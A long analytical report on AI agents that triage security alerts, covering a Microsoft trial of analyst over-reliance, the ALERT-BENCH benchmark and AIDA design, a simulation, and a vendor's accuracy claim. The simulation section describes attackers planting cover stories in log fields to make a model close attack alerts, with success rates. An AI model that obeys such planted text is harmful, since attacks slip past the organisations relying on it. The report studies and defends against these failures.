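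### What analysts missed when they saw the verdict

| Email | Aware analysts who called it malicious | Control analysts who called it malicious | p-value of the difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack that the agent flagged | 88% | 82% | 0.367 |
| Harmless email that it wrongly flagged | 54% | 48% | 0.568 |
| Harmless email that it cleared | 14% | 35% | 0.009 |
| Attack that it wrongly cleared | 54% | 83% | 0.001 |

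When the agent wrongly cleared an attack, 26 of the 56 analysts who saw its verdict (46%) also missed the attack, compared with 9 of the 52 who worked without AI (17%). The difference is 29 points, but each analyst saw only one planted miss, so this estimate is uncertain, with a rough 95% confidence interval of 12 to 46 points. Even a 12-point difference would matter to a SOC that relies on people to catch the agent's mistakes.

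The agent's verdicts also reduced false alarms. Analysts without AI called 35% of the emails the agent had correctly cleared malicious, compared with 14% for analysts who saw its verdict. However, analysts who followed the agent missed more attacks, and they could not tell which of its verdicts were wrong.

Bono had told the Aware group that about 95% of the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were correct. With 20 cleared emails in the queue, an analyst could have expected about one to be an attack. Such warnings may do little to stop people from following wrong advice. In an experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, participants sorted images by their proportions of dark and light cells. People who used AI made errors on 35% of the images where its advice was wrong, or 32% if the researchers had warned them about its mistakes. People without AI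 made errors on 4% of the same images.

The analysts showed no significant extra deference to the agent's malicious verdicts, and Bono concludes that they did not rubber-stamp them. This is plausible but less certain than it sounds, because each analyst saw only one planted false alarm, and the results are compatible with the agent's verdict making analysts up to about 25 percentage points more likely to accept a false alarm. Bono also points out that the Aware group spent 53% more time on malicious emails than the Control group. But most of those emails were among the first five in the queue, when analysts were still getting used to the task, and the Aware group also had an explanation to read.

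The order of the queue could also explain part of the 46%. Aware analysts reached the planted miss among 19 harmless emails, after they had dealt with the obvious attacks. The Blind group saw the emails in the same order without the verdicts, so its miss rate would show how much the order matters, but Bono reports that rate only for the Aware and Control groups.

The planted misses also differ from real ones. The agent had originally recognised all of these emails as attacks, so they contained signs that an attentive reader could find. Emails that fool the agent may also fool people, in which case analysts without AI would miss more than 17% of them.

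### Why a harmless verdict is hard to check

The agent's explanations may explain why analysts deferred more to one kind of verdict. In one example, the agent calls an email malicious because it contains a fake DocuSign notice whose link leads to a different domain. An analyst can check the link in seconds. In another, the agent calls an email harmless because it found no evidence of phishing and the branding and unsubscribe options fit a professional newsletter. To check that, an analyst has to review the email from scratch for anything the agent may have missed.

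This difference fits the theory in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) that people use an explanation to catch an AI's mistakes when checking the explanation is easier than doing the task themselves. Across five experiments with 731 people, explanations reduced over-reliance only when this was true, according to the summary in *AI Watchdog* (2026). The Microsoft trial did not test this theory, and its explanations for the planted misses were fakes chosen to be hard to catch.

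*It is Not Yet Another Tool*, a field study of six analysts at a university SOC, shows how evidence that is easy to check can make analysts more willing to use an AI assistant. The analysts used the assistant on 108 tickets. At first it reported its lookups as text, and analysts hardly used it because they could not tell a real result from an invented one without repeating the lookup. The researchers then had the assistant attach screenshots of the pages it had consulted, and analysts kept at least some of these in 90% of the later tickets.

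But a screenshot shows only what the assistant looked at. Judging by the study's totals, analysts accepted all 38 of its harmless verdicts. They changed 36 of the other 70, making 34 less serious and only two more serious. The researchers take these corrections as a sign that analysts did not trust the assistant blindly. That seems fair for the alarming verdicts, but the study had no independent ground truth, so an attack among the 38 could have gone unnoticed. Many corrections drew on local knowledge. For example, the assistant was unsure about a type of internet tunnel that the analysts knew students often set up on their own devices.

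The kind of explanation an AI gives may also matter. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025), 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students judged simulated alerts with four kinds of explanation.

| Explanation | Correct judgments | Average time per alert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 seconds |
| Two or three sentences of reasoning | 71% | 16.7 seconds |
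| What would change the verdict, such as a different source address | 78% | 21.2 seconds |
| Confidence bar with optional reasoning | 82% | 19.1 seconds |

Written reasoning was the fastest to use, but novices tended to trust it too much. The third kind lets the analyst test the AI's logic, for example by asking whether it would still raise the alert if the address were not on a list of known threats. This took longer and required the most effort. The difference between the last two kinds was not statistically significant.

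We can learn little about oversight from these results, because Rajhans doesn't report separately how people did when the AI was wrong. The study also had no group that worked without explanations, so even the best format might be worse than none. Rajhans works for Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products, and describes the guidelines drawn from this small study as preliminary. One guideline is to log which explanations an analyst opened before deciding, which would help auditors whichever format a SOC chooses.

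### The price of reviewing what the agent clears

Bono argues that analysts gain little from reading cleared emails because they usually agree with the agent. This claim can be tested with the trial's figures. With an agent recall of 80%, analysts who review only flagged emails find 0.8 × 0.88, or about 70% of all attacks. If they also read the cleared emails and see the verdicts, they find another 0.2 × 0.54, or about 11% of all attacks. If they detect attacks in the cleared emails at the Control group's rate, they instead find another 0.2 × 0.83, or about 17%.

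Suppose employees report 1,000 emails, 120 of which are attacks. The agent flags 120 emails, including 96 attacks, and clears 880, including 24 attacks. The table applies the trial's error rates and average times. The paper labels those times as seconds, but the totals make sense only as minutes, at roughly two minutes per email and 50 to 57 minutes per queue.

| Policy | Attacks found | Harmless emails called malicious | Analyst hours |
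| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Analysts read everything without AI | 99 | 310 | 39 |
| The agent decides alone | 96 | 24 | 0 |
| Analysts read only the flagged emails | 84 | 13 | 5 |
| They also read the cleared emails and see the verdicts | 97 | 130 | 32 |
| They also read the cleared emails without seeing the verdicts | 104 | 310 | 40 |

If analysts read the cleared emails with the verdicts visible, they find 13 more attacks in 27 extra hours, or about two hours per attack. With the verdicts hidden, they find 20 instead of 13 and spend 35 extra hours, which is slightly less time per attack. But they would also mistakenly call about 300 cleared emails malicious, and somebody would have to look at those again. Reading the flagged emails takes less than four minutes per attack found.

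Bono's policy is therefore defensible for a SOC with few analysts, particularly if nobody had time to read most of the reports before. His reason for it is weaker, because analysts in the Control group disagreed with the agent's mistakes far more often. Much of the agreement he cites probably arose because the other analysts saw the agent's verdict. A bank's fraud team might also be willing to spend 30 hours to avoid missing 13 to 20 attacks per 1,000 emails.

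The second row also raises a problem for the policy. When analysts review the flagged emails, they remove 11 false alarms but also reject about 12 real attacks. The trial's scoring counts an attack four times as much as a false alarm, so the review makes the result worse. A SOC could instead let the agent quarantine everything it flags and have analysts spend the same five hours on about 130 of the cleared emails, with the agent's verdicts hidden. They would find about three more attacks among those emails, bringing the total caught to 99 instead of 84, but there would be more false alarms. I would not build a policy on this estimate alone, because real analysts have more information than the trial's folders contained and may confirm more of the flagged attacks.

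The 83% detection rate may also be too optimistic for a review of cleared emails. Attacks made up one in five emails in the Control group's queue but only about one in 37 of the cleared emails in this example, so alert fatigue could lower the rate. Analysts who receive only cleared emails also know the agent's verdict without seeing it, so a blind review has to include some emails that the agent flagged. Reviewing only a random sample of cleared emails would take much less work but catch few attacks.

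### Deciding before seeing the agent's answer

A SOC could also reverse the usual order and ask analysts for their own verdict before showing them the agent's. This is meant to prevent anchoring, where people start from the first answer they see and adjust it too little. *Who Goes First?* (2022) found a higher risk of anchoring in clinical imaging when participants saw the AI's findings straight away than when they had to make a provisional diagnosis first. But according to *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), people who see the AI's recommendation first decide faster and feel more confident.

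Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested whether people judge more accurately before or after seeing an AI's assessment. In the study, 150 members of the public in Spain read witness statements and judged whether a defendant was likely to be guilty, with help from a fictitious AI that was wrong in one case out of three. In the case the AI got wrong, 66% of those who judged first gave the right answer, compared with 37% of those who had already seen the AI's assessment.

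The advantage mostly disappeared at the next step, when the people who had judged first saw the AI's wrong assessment and could confirm or change it. After this step, 43% of them had the right answer, compared with 34% at the equivalent step among those who saw the AI first, a difference that could be due to chance. The people who judged first did worse on the two cases where the AI was right. Of this group, 35% judged both cases correctly, compared with 63% of those who saw the AI first.

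Experts may be more likely to keep their first judgment. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether more than 25% of the cells in a tissue sample were tumour cells, then saw an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of the threshold 67 times, correcting 29 mistakes and abandoning 38 correct judgments. Those 38 are about 7% of all assessments, including those where the AI was right, so this figure can't be compared directly with the 46% in Microsoft's trial. Time pressure did not make such switches more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

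Asking people to decide first does not always work. *AI Watchdog* describes research on psychiatric assessments of violence risk with 373 participants. Three methods of making people think before accepting the AI's advice all failed to reduce its influence. None of these studies involved security alerts, and most participants in the Spanish experiments had no training in the task.

The results from Spain are another reason for a SOC to keep the analyst's first verdict on the ticket, as it could with AI-drafted summaries. When the analyst and the agent disagree, the SOC could send the ticket to a second person who sees the evidence but neither verdict. It would probably have to limit this second review to a few kinds of email, since analysts without AI disagreed with the agent on about a third of the emails it correctly judged harmless.

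### Over-reliance after months of use

Each analyst in Microsoft's trial used the agent for less than an hour on average, but practitioners worry more about what happens after months of mostly correct verdicts. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 SOC staff at 17 organisations, all of whom had used language models. The interviewees rated five risks, and in almost all the interviews they rated over-reliance highest, above hallucinations, where a model makes up false information. Their main reason was that an analyst who trusts a wrong answer may miss an attack.

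One SOC manager described how over-reliance could develop. The tool works well, so people skip one review, then more, until the model makes most of the decisions and nobody has noticed the change. Participants also blamed tiredness, time pressure and a weaker sense of personal responsibility when a machine shares the decision. A few admitted that they did not always check a model's output themselves. These are opinions, and the researchers had put over-reliance on the list of risks, but they suggest that reliance might grow over time, which a one-hour trial cannot measure. The trial also could not show whether analysts would become more careful after discovering that the agent had missed an attack.

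The practitioners thought that people with less expertise were more likely to trust a model. Rajhans saw the same tendency with written explanations. In Microsoft's trial, however, recall was eight or nine points higher among analysts with less than a year of experience than among the others, perhaps because they handle more reported phishing emails in their daily work. That figure covers attacks in general, so it doesn't show whether the less experienced analysts were better at resisting the agent's mistakes.

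Deference to AI varies widely between groups and tasks. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) estimated that cadets at West Point, the US military academy, followed wrong AI advice on an easy identification task 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the general public. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) found that many studies reported automation bias, while others found little or none. The 46% is therefore a poor guide to how often analysts at another SOC would accept an agent's mistake.

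The problem could be worse in practice because disagreeing with the agent may take more effort than it did in the trial, where an analyst could overrule it with one click. In a SOC, overruling a verdict that an email is harmless may mean reopening a ticket and writing a handover for tier 2. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work.

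Most of Thurner's participants wanted language models to lean towards false positives and leave the final check to people. Finding more attacks this way might take less analyst time than reviewing cleared emails. If the agent in the earlier example flagged 240 emails instead of 120, and so caught 95% of the attacks, analysts who read only the flagged emails would find about 100 attacks in nine hours. The 95% is invented, and Microsoft's agent may not reach it by flagging 240 emails. More false alarms could also make analysts trust the flagged emails less.

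A SOC can measure how much its own analysts defer to the agent by repeating Bono's method. It could occasionally put a known phishing email in the queue with a false "harmless" verdict and a plausible explanation, and count how many analysts object. Other analysts would need to judge the same email without seeing the verdict or explanation, to separate the effect of the verdict from the difficulty of the email. The SOC must disable the links in these emails, and should remove the false verdicts from its records afterwards so that colleagues don't later rely on them as precedents.

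## ALERT-BENCH: where AI agents go wrong when they investigate alerts

In October 2026, Tsegai and colleagues published a test in which AI triage agents made hundreds of errors on their own, whereas Bono had to plant the agent's errors in Microsoft's trial. The researchers kept a trace of every investigation, so they could look for what the agents did differently when they dismissed an attack.

### A recorded attack and a live SIEM

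ALERT-BENCH uses logs that the Austrian Institute of Technology recorded while it attacked a model company network. The institute labelled the log entries that the attack produced. Tsegai and colleagues replayed four days of these logs through Wazuh, an open-source SIEM, which raised alerts as it would in a working SOC. They counted an alert as attack-related if it matched a labelled entry and benign otherwise. The people who labelled the data had also launched the attack, so the ground truth is better than most SOCs have.

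The researchers sampled 1,247 alerts, 225 of them attack-related, and gave each agent one alert at a time with no other evidence. The agent could search for related alerts, follow an address or a user name through the logs, count alerts over a period and look for unusual patterns. It chose its own searches and decided when it had seen enough, then dismissed or escalated the alert and gave its reasons. The labels stayed hidden until scoring.

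Other benchmarks leave out much of this work. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 classified 98 of 100 alerts correctly, but each alert came with a selected recording of network traffic, and the alerts were split evenly between attacks and false positives. The two tests also used different models and attacks, so we can't attribute the gap between their results to the search for evidence alone.

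### 93% accuracy with four in ten attack alerts missed

Tsegai and colleagues compared five common ways of organising an agent's reasoning. All five used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, with the same search tools.

| Method | How it reaches a verdict | Most searches allowed | Attack alerts dismissed (of 225) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct-Prompt | Makes a few searches and decides in one pass | 3 | 91 (40%) |
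| ReAct | Uses each result to choose the next search | 5 | 116 (52%) |
| Self-Consistency | Runs three ReAct investigations and takes a majority vote | 15 | 122 (54%) |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own verdict | 7 | 115 (51%) |
| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, then writes and answers checking questions | 10 | 158 (70%) |

The counts for ReAct and Self-Refine can be worked out from the paper's other totals. Direct-Prompt, the simplest method, did best, and Chain-of-Verification did worst despite using more than six times as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes and its provider charges for).

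The paper gives Direct-Prompt a recall of 0.596 and an F1 score of 0.744, which is enough to reconstruct its errors. A recall of 0.596 means that it escalated 134 of the 225 attack alerts and dismissed 91. The F1 score can be written as

F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of attack alerts escalated, FP the number of benign alerts escalated and FN the number of attack alerts dismissed. With TP = 134 and FN = 91, only FP = 1 gives a score of 0.744.

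| | Escalated | Dismissed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack alerts | 134 | 91 |
| Benign alerts | 1 | 1,021 |

Direct-Prompt was therefore right on 1,155 of 1,247 alerts, or 92.6%. An agent that dismissed every alert would have scored 82%. If attacks made up only 2% of the alerts and the error rates stayed the same, Direct-Prompt's accuracy would rise to 99%, even though it would still dismiss four in ten attack alerts.

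The five methods often missed different alerts. All of them dismissed the same 26 attack alerts, but each of the other 199 was escalated by at least one method. A SOC could run all five and send an alert to analysts if any method escalated it. On this sample, that would catch 88% of the attack alerts and send 27% of all alerts to analysts.

### What the traces revealed

Sometimes none of an agent's searches returned any records. When this happened with an attack alert, ReAct dismissed the alert 98.6% of the time, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned records. For Direct-Prompt, the rates were 80.0% and 27.6%. The agents treated an empty result as a sign that the alert was harmless.

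Finding no records gave the agents almost no evidence of whether an alert was an attack. The published totals imply that roughly a fifth of investigations returned no records, for attack and benign alerts alike. A result that is equally common in both groups should leave the odds of an attack unchanged. The agents' habit of dismissing alerts when they found no records was easy to overlook because most alerts were benign. Investigations without records led to 937 correct dismissals and 211 missed attack alerts, so an agent that always dismissed in this situation would usually be right.

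Some attack alerts may leave fewer records and be harder to judge, whatever the agent does. But the choice of searches also mattered. Direct-Prompt and ReAct performed about equally well on attack alerts when they found records, but ReAct found none much more often. Searching for longer didn't solve this, because ReAct became less likely to escalate an attack alert with each empty result. Its escalation rate fell from 86.5% with no empty results to 11.9% after two.

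Empty searches can't explain most of the errors, though. Across the five methods, the agents missed attack alerts 602 times, and in 391 of those cases they had found at least one record.

Self-Refine and Chain-of-Verification, two methods that ask an agent to check its own work, both lowered its score. Self-Refine changed 95 verdicts, 16 from wrong to right and 79 from right to wrong. Its main effect was to raise false alarms from 8 to 65. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 verdicts but made 132 correct ones wrong, and the number of attack alerts it caught fell from 121 to 67. In 74 of its 95 changes, Self-Refine had found no new records and was only reinterpreting those it already had. A model that reviews its own verdict starts from an existing answer, as did the analysts in Microsoft's trial who saw the agent's verdict.

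The agents also did not investigate more thoroughly before dismissing an alert than before escalating it. The number of searches differed by at most 25%, and four of the five methods had found fewer records when they dismissed. Chain-of-Verification, for example, averaged 1.68 searches that returned results before a dismissal and 2.55 before an escalation. This partly repeats the result about empty searches, since agents that escalate when they find records will have found more records before escalating. The gap still matters because few dismissals are reviewed.

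### How AIDA reaches a verdict

Tsegai and colleagues designed a system called AIDA to address these weaknesses. It divides the investigation among four components, three of which use a language model.

1. The Strategist reads the alert and decides what evidence it needs. The Executor, an ordinary program, runs the searches and records whether each one returned records, returned nothing or failed.
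2. After at most five searches, the Strategist must commit to a proposed verdict and cite the evidence for it.
3. The Adversary receives the verdict and the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning. It looks for evidence that contradicts the verdict or for missing evidence that could change it.
4. The Judge weighs the verdict and the challenge against the evidence. To escalate, it needs concrete evidence of malicious activity. To dismiss, it needs evidence of a harmless cause or an investigation complete enough to justify closing the alert.
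5. If something important is missing, the Judge can name it and send the case back to the Strategist, for up to three rounds in total.

Each step goes into the ledger, a record to which the system can only add.

In one example, the user rebecca.blake logged in to her email seven times in three minutes from one internal address. The Strategist thought this looked like a script and proposed to escalate, with a stated confidence of 95%. The Adversary objected that there had been no failed or external logins, and that a mail program reconnecting would produce the same pattern. The Judge dismissed the alert, and the label confirms it was benign. In a real company, though, an intruder using her computer and a stolen password could leave the same records. An analyst could find out by asking her, which the agents had no way to do.

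Of the 1,247 alerts, 225 were attack-related. AIDA missed 7 of these (3.1%) and escalated 12 benign alerts. It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. A perfect agent would have sent 18.0%, the share that were attack-related. If the same error rates held for the 1,020 alerts in the first section's example, 20 of which were attacks, AIDA would escalate about 31 alerts, including 19 of the attacks. Analysts would need about five hours to review these, compared with 170 for the whole queue. At an average of $0.109 per alert, the model would cost about $111 a day.

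### Most of the improvement came from the first agent

The paper's results suggest that the fall in missed attacks came from AIDA's Strategist, although the paper presents AIDA as a remedy built on independent challenge and a demanding Judge. The Judge overturned the Strategist 31 times, always correctly, and each time it dismissed a benign alert that the Strategist had marked for escalation. With GPT-4.1, it also never requested a second round. The Strategist's own verdicts must therefore have caught the same 218 attack alerts as the Judge's final verdicts, with 43 false alarms instead of 12.

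The researchers also removed parts of AIDA and tested what was left on 300 of the alerts. The counts below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Version | Attack alerts missed (of 54) | False alarms (of 246) | Tokens per alert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strategist decides alone | 4 | 5 | 6,737 |
| Adversary decides | 3 | 9 | 14,589 |
| Judge decides without an Adversary | 2 | 4 | 15,383 |
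| Complete AIDA | 4 | 1 | 36,988 |

The Strategist alone missed no more attack alerts than the complete system and used less than a fifth of the tokens. The other two agents mainly reduced false alarms. Having a Judge decide instead of the Adversary raised the F1 score by more than chance would explain, but the Adversary's contribution could be due to chance.

The Strategist's instructions probably account for much of its success. In them, the researchers told the model that a wrong dismissal is far worse than a wrong escalation and that an empty search doesn't show that an alert is benign. They also told it that an alert's text may be the only evidence of a network scan, and advised escalating if that text shows signs of an attacker's tool. This is good advice, and it also fits the test closely, since nearly all of the attack alerts came from scanning tools. The researchers had refined the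 instructions on 170 other alerts from the same four days.

The paper doesn't report how the five simpler methods would have done with these instructions. A SOC could test this with little effort by changing its own agent's instructions before adding three more components.

### One web scan in a simulated company

The largest limitation is the narrow range of attacks. Two rules, both triggered by error responses from a web server, raised 220 of the 225 attack alerts. Most of the attack alerts came from two attack phases, a search for hidden directories on the site (126 alerts) and a scan of its WordPress software for weaknesses (94). Neither rule raised any benign alerts in the sample.

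Someone who knew this could beat AIDA with a filter that escalates every alert from those two rules. It would catch 97.8% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, for an F1 score of 0.989, compared with AIDA's 0.958. The filter would be useless on many real websites, where ordinary visitors also cause errors. Uetz and colleagues used the same four days of logs in their study of alert ranking, and found that severity level alone ranked the Wazuh alerts almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. It did much worse on most of their other datasets.

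The other five attack alerts came from scans of network services and attempts to gain administrator rights. AIDA caught one of the five, and subtraction gives one for Direct-Prompt too. Five alerts are too few to compare the systems on these attacks, but because the counts are equal, AIDA's whole advantage comes from recognising web scans.

The figures also count individual alerts, and all 225 belong to one attack. Direct-Prompt dismissed 91 of them but escalated 134, so an analyst would have had many chances to notice the attacker. If an attack raised only one or two alerts, a single wrong dismissal could cause the analyst to miss it. A SOC might also not consider dismissing a scan a mistake. NCSA's SOC, for instance, blocked many scanners automatically.

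The model company had no real employees either. *DeepChronos* (2026), which uses the same collection to test attack detection, describes eight synthetic datasets from 2022, each with four to six days of harmless activity and a multi-step attack. Automated programs imitated the users' normal behaviour, according to *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025), a survey of such collections. The Strategist was probably right that a script had produced rebecca.blake's logins, because all her activity was scripted. An agent could learn from such data to dismiss patterns that would be suspicious in a real office.

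Researchers have argued about artificial test data for decades. In 1998 and 1999, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory ran large comparisons of intrusion detection systems for DARPA, the US defence research agency. Because of privacy concerns, it generated both the normal traffic and the attacks. Haines, Rossey and Lippmann, in *Extending the DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluations*, describe both as realistic. McHugh (2000), in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, objected that the laboratory had not shown this. The laboratory said its traffic resembled samples from Air Force bases, but apart from a claim about the words in emails, it did not publish the statistics behind the comparison. If the artificial traffic caused more or fewer false alarms than real traffic, the measured false-alarm rates would be a poor guide to performance in the field. He also thought the evaluation favoured systems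 tuned to its particular mix of attacks and normal traffic. McHugh knew of no other large-scale attempt at an objective comparison, and worried that researchers would build later systems around the evaluation's data.

ALERT-BENCH avoids part of this problem because its source data and labelling method are public, so other researchers can check how realistic they are. But a public dataset can't show how an agent would cope with a company's undocumented scanners and forgotten firewall rules.

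### A second scenario and other models

Tsegai and colleagues also ran AIDA on another scenario from the same collection, which included password cracking and data theft. Only about 6% of its 337 alerts were attack-related. With the same instructions as before, AIDA caught 19 of the 20 attack alerts and raised two false alarms. They report no results for the five simpler methods on this scenario, so AIDA can be compared with them only on the web scan.

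The one miss shows a weakness in the design. The Strategist searched for a web address that the attacker had requested only once, so it found only the original alert. A search for the attacker's other requests might have revealed the scan. The Adversary, which can ask for missing evidence but can't search for it, agreed that the alert was harmless, and so did the Judge.

AIDA's performance depended heavily on the model. The researchers tested five publicly downloadable models on the 300 alerts used for the reduced versions.

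| Model | Attack alerts missed (of 54) | False alarms (of 246) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 4 | 1 |
| Gemma4 31B | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 21 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13 | 30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49 | 43 |

The number in each name gives the model's size in billions of parameters. Qwen3.5, one of the smallest, had the same totals as GPT-4.1, while a model 13 times its size missed 21 attack alerts. A SOC that changes the model inside its agent therefore needs to repeat the whole test, even if the new model is larger.

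GPT-4.1 was a year and a half old when the paper appeared, so a newer model might make fewer of the mistakes found in the traces, with or without AIDA. Each method also investigated each alert only once, so the results don't show how often an agent would reach a different verdict on a second attempt.

There is some evidence that dividing the work among several agents helps. *CORTEX* tested this on real alert investigations from working SOCs. Its group of agents had a false-positive rate of 14.2%, compared with 24.9% for a single agent with the same tools, but took 152 seconds per alert instead of 45. The main results don't show how many attacks each system missed, and the labels came from the SOCs' final verdicts, so an attack that the analysts had dismissed would count as benign.

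### A simulation that counts lost attacks

The agents in ALERT-BENCH went wrong partly because of the searches they chose. A simulation from November 2026 suggests that a model can also dismiss many attacks when it receives the evidence with the alert. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) simulated a company of 200 people with systems modelled on Google's published descriptions. Detection software combined weak signals into alerts. A language model then received each alert with up to 25 of the events behind it and background on the people and machines involved. The model could close the alert as benign.

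Canale counted the attack alerts that the model closed and the attacks that it lost. An attack counted as lost if the software had detected it but the model closed all of its alerts.

| Who decides | False positives a day | Attack alerts closed | Detected attacks lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No model, every alert goes to an analyst | 32.7 | None | None |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 2.7 | 31 of 59 | 17 of 39 |
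| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite with limits on what it may close | 7.3 | 17 of 59 | 11 of 39 |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 21 of 59 | 12 of 39 |
| Gemini 4 as an agent that can search for more evidence | 9.3 | 18 of 46 | 9 of 39 |

When either model decided freely, it dismissed about 90% of the false positives, but also a third to a half of the alerts that showed an attack. A SOC that measured only queue length would consider this a success. The model's answers cited only events in the evidence, so the wrong dismissals did not come from invented facts.

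The limits in the third row allowed the model to close an alert only if its stated confidence was at least 90% and the detection software had given the alert a risk score below 0.9. With these limits, six of the 17 lost attacks reached analysts. A more complete version used better detection rules and sent the riskiest alerts directly to analysts, bypassing the model. Over three simulated runs, the software detected 127 attacks. Of these, 102 reached analysts regardless of the model's decisions, and Gemini 4 lost none of the other 25. It closed 109 alerts that showed attack activity, but each of those attacks had another alert that reached analysts. The model lost four attacks in three new runs, and Canale concludes that the perfect result was specific to the first three runs and not a property of the design.

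The simulation was not fully realistic, because it contained about 49 attacks a day, far more than a company of 200 people would face, and every system kept complete logs. Canale was also testing an architecture from his own design essay. On real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which came from a single source, his detection software found the simulated intruders only once within a limit of 100 false positives a day. A triage model could not have helped with the other intrusions, because they raised no alerts.

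### What an agent should have to show before dismissing an alert

AIDA's requirement for dismissal is stricter than ordinary practice, but its second option is vague because somebody has to decide when an investigation is "complete enough". The Judge's instructions also allow it to dismiss an alert whose text contains no sign of an attacker's tools, scanning or unusual behaviour, but a careful attacker may leave no such signs.

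An empty search should count towards a dismissal only if the same search would probably have found something during an attack. Suppose an agent investigates the file server that contacted forty machines at 02:14 and finds no successful logins on any of them. It could run the same search for a time when an administrator is known to have logged in. If that also returns nothing, the logs are missing or the search is wrong, and the agent has learned nothing about the attack. This check takes one more search and would work equally well for human analysts.

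An agent should also check evidence that an alert has a harmless cause, because an attacker may have written it. Canale had a model play an attacker who could write text into fields such as a program's command line, see the verdict and try again. Plain instructions like "classify as benign" rarely worked. Cover stories worked more often, such as a note that the site reliability team had authorised a tool for an urgent repair. Within eight attempts, such stories persuaded flash-lite to close 56% of the cases it had not already closed without them. Gemini 4 closed 17% after one attempt, and three more attempts made no difference. An agent should therefore look for the explanation in a source that the suspected intruder can't edit, such as the company's register of approved repairs.

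A SOC also has to choose how much doubt it will accept when closing alerts. Canale trained a small model with a reward of 1 for closing a false positive, −1 for closing an attack, 0.5 for sending an attack to an analyst and 0 for sending a false positive. If *p* is the probability that an alert is an attack, the average reward is 1 − 2*p* for closing it and 0.5*p* for sending it to an analyst. Closing therefore has the higher average reward whenever *p* is below 0.4, a very lax standard for security. On types of attack absent from its training, the model wrongly closed 36% of attack alerts before training with these rewards and 43–86% afterward, depending on the run. Canale suspects the reward caused this increase but could not test this directly, and a heavier penalty for closing attacks gave mixed results.

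If a SOC considers a missed attack 99 times as bad as a needless review, it should close an alert only when the chance of an attack is below 1%. To estimate that chance, the SOC would have to measure how often the agent is wrong on alerts whose correct answers are known. It can't rely on the model's stated confidence, which was 95% for the Strategist on rebecca.blake and 90% for every answer from Canale's small models.

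### Investigation traces as audit records

An auditor with only the agents' verdicts could see that they missed attacks but not why. In ALERT-BENCH, the trace of each investigation contains every search with its exact terms and results, and any provisional verdict. It also distinguishes a search that failed from one that ran and found nothing. To check their analysis, the researchers wrote a second program that read the traces differently. Its results matched the first program's on whether the agent had found any records in all 6,235 investigations.

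A SOC could use such traces to choose which dismissals to re-examine. Across the five simpler methods, about 18% of the dismissals made without any records were missed attack alerts, compared with about 9% of the others. A supervisor who started with the dismissals made without records would find mistakes about twice as fast, but would still need to sample the others because they contained most of the misses. Both percentages would be far lower in a real SOC, where attacks are rarer.

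AIDA's ledger stores shortened versions of the search results, so an auditor would also need the original logs. Tsegai and colleagues have not yet tested whether analysts review alerts faster with the ledger or overrule the agent more often when it is wrong.

Other designers shorten the record much further. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage*, reduce explanations of 10–15 steps to three to five bullet points, keeping the steps that most affect the model's prediction relative to their length. They then train models to write this way, which saves time and tokens. An analyst with two minutes per alert may well prefer the short version. But it could easily omit a search that returned nothing, and the auditor would then have no sign that the agent had looked in the wrong place. A SOC can show the analyst the short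 version and store the full trace with the ticket.

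## A vendor's claim of 99.7% agreement with analysts

Tsegai and colleagues could count their agents' mistakes because the recorded attack came with labels. A company choosing an AI triage agent rarely has labelled alerts of its own and usually starts from the vendor's figures. In August 2026 Stellar Cyber, which sells software for SOCs, published results from 124 days of customer trials of its triage agent. The agent evaluated 138,475 alerts. According to Help Net Security's *Stellar Cyber’s Auto-Triage AI matches human analysts 99.7% of the time*, it agreed with human analysts on 99.7% of verdicts.

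### Two totals for the same trials

According to Stellar Cyber's release, the agent closed 64% of all 138,475 alerts as false positives, escalated 15% and labelled the rest informational. That would mean about 88,600 closures and 20,800 escalations. Help Net Security's *Analysts got 19 minutes back every hour* reports only 8,047 closures and 1,875 escalations, and describes the closures as 64% of the verdicts issued. These counts imply similar totals of about 12,600 verdicts (8,047 ÷ 0.64) and 12,500 verdicts (1,875 ÷ 0.15), so the agent probably gave verdicts on only about 9% of the alerts.

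The claimed savings also fit a total of 8,047 closures better than 88,600. Stellar Cyber says they equal the work of 1.5 full-time analysts a year. If an analyst works 1,800 hours a year, that is roughly 920 hours in 124 days, or seven minutes for each of 8,047 closures. Across 88,600 closures, it would be 37 seconds each, which is very little time for an investigation.

The release does not explain the difference, but the product's manual suggests a possible reason. According to Stellar Cyber's *Alert Auto Triage*, the software groups alerts into cases and, by default, analyses only cases with a severity score of at least 75. Alerts outside those cases get no verdict. If the trials worked this way, the software could have received 138,475 alerts and judged about 12,600.

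A heading in the release, "64% of False Positives closed; 15% of True Positives escalated", adds a third reading. The heading is almost certainly just badly worded, but taken literally it would mean that the agent failed to escalate 85% of the real threats. A buyer should still ask for the counts behind every percentage. The 99.7% could mean any of the following.

| If the 99.7% refers to | Total | Disagreements |
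| --- | --- | --- |
| All alerts | 138,475 | about 415 |
| Verdicts issued | about 12,600 | about 38 |
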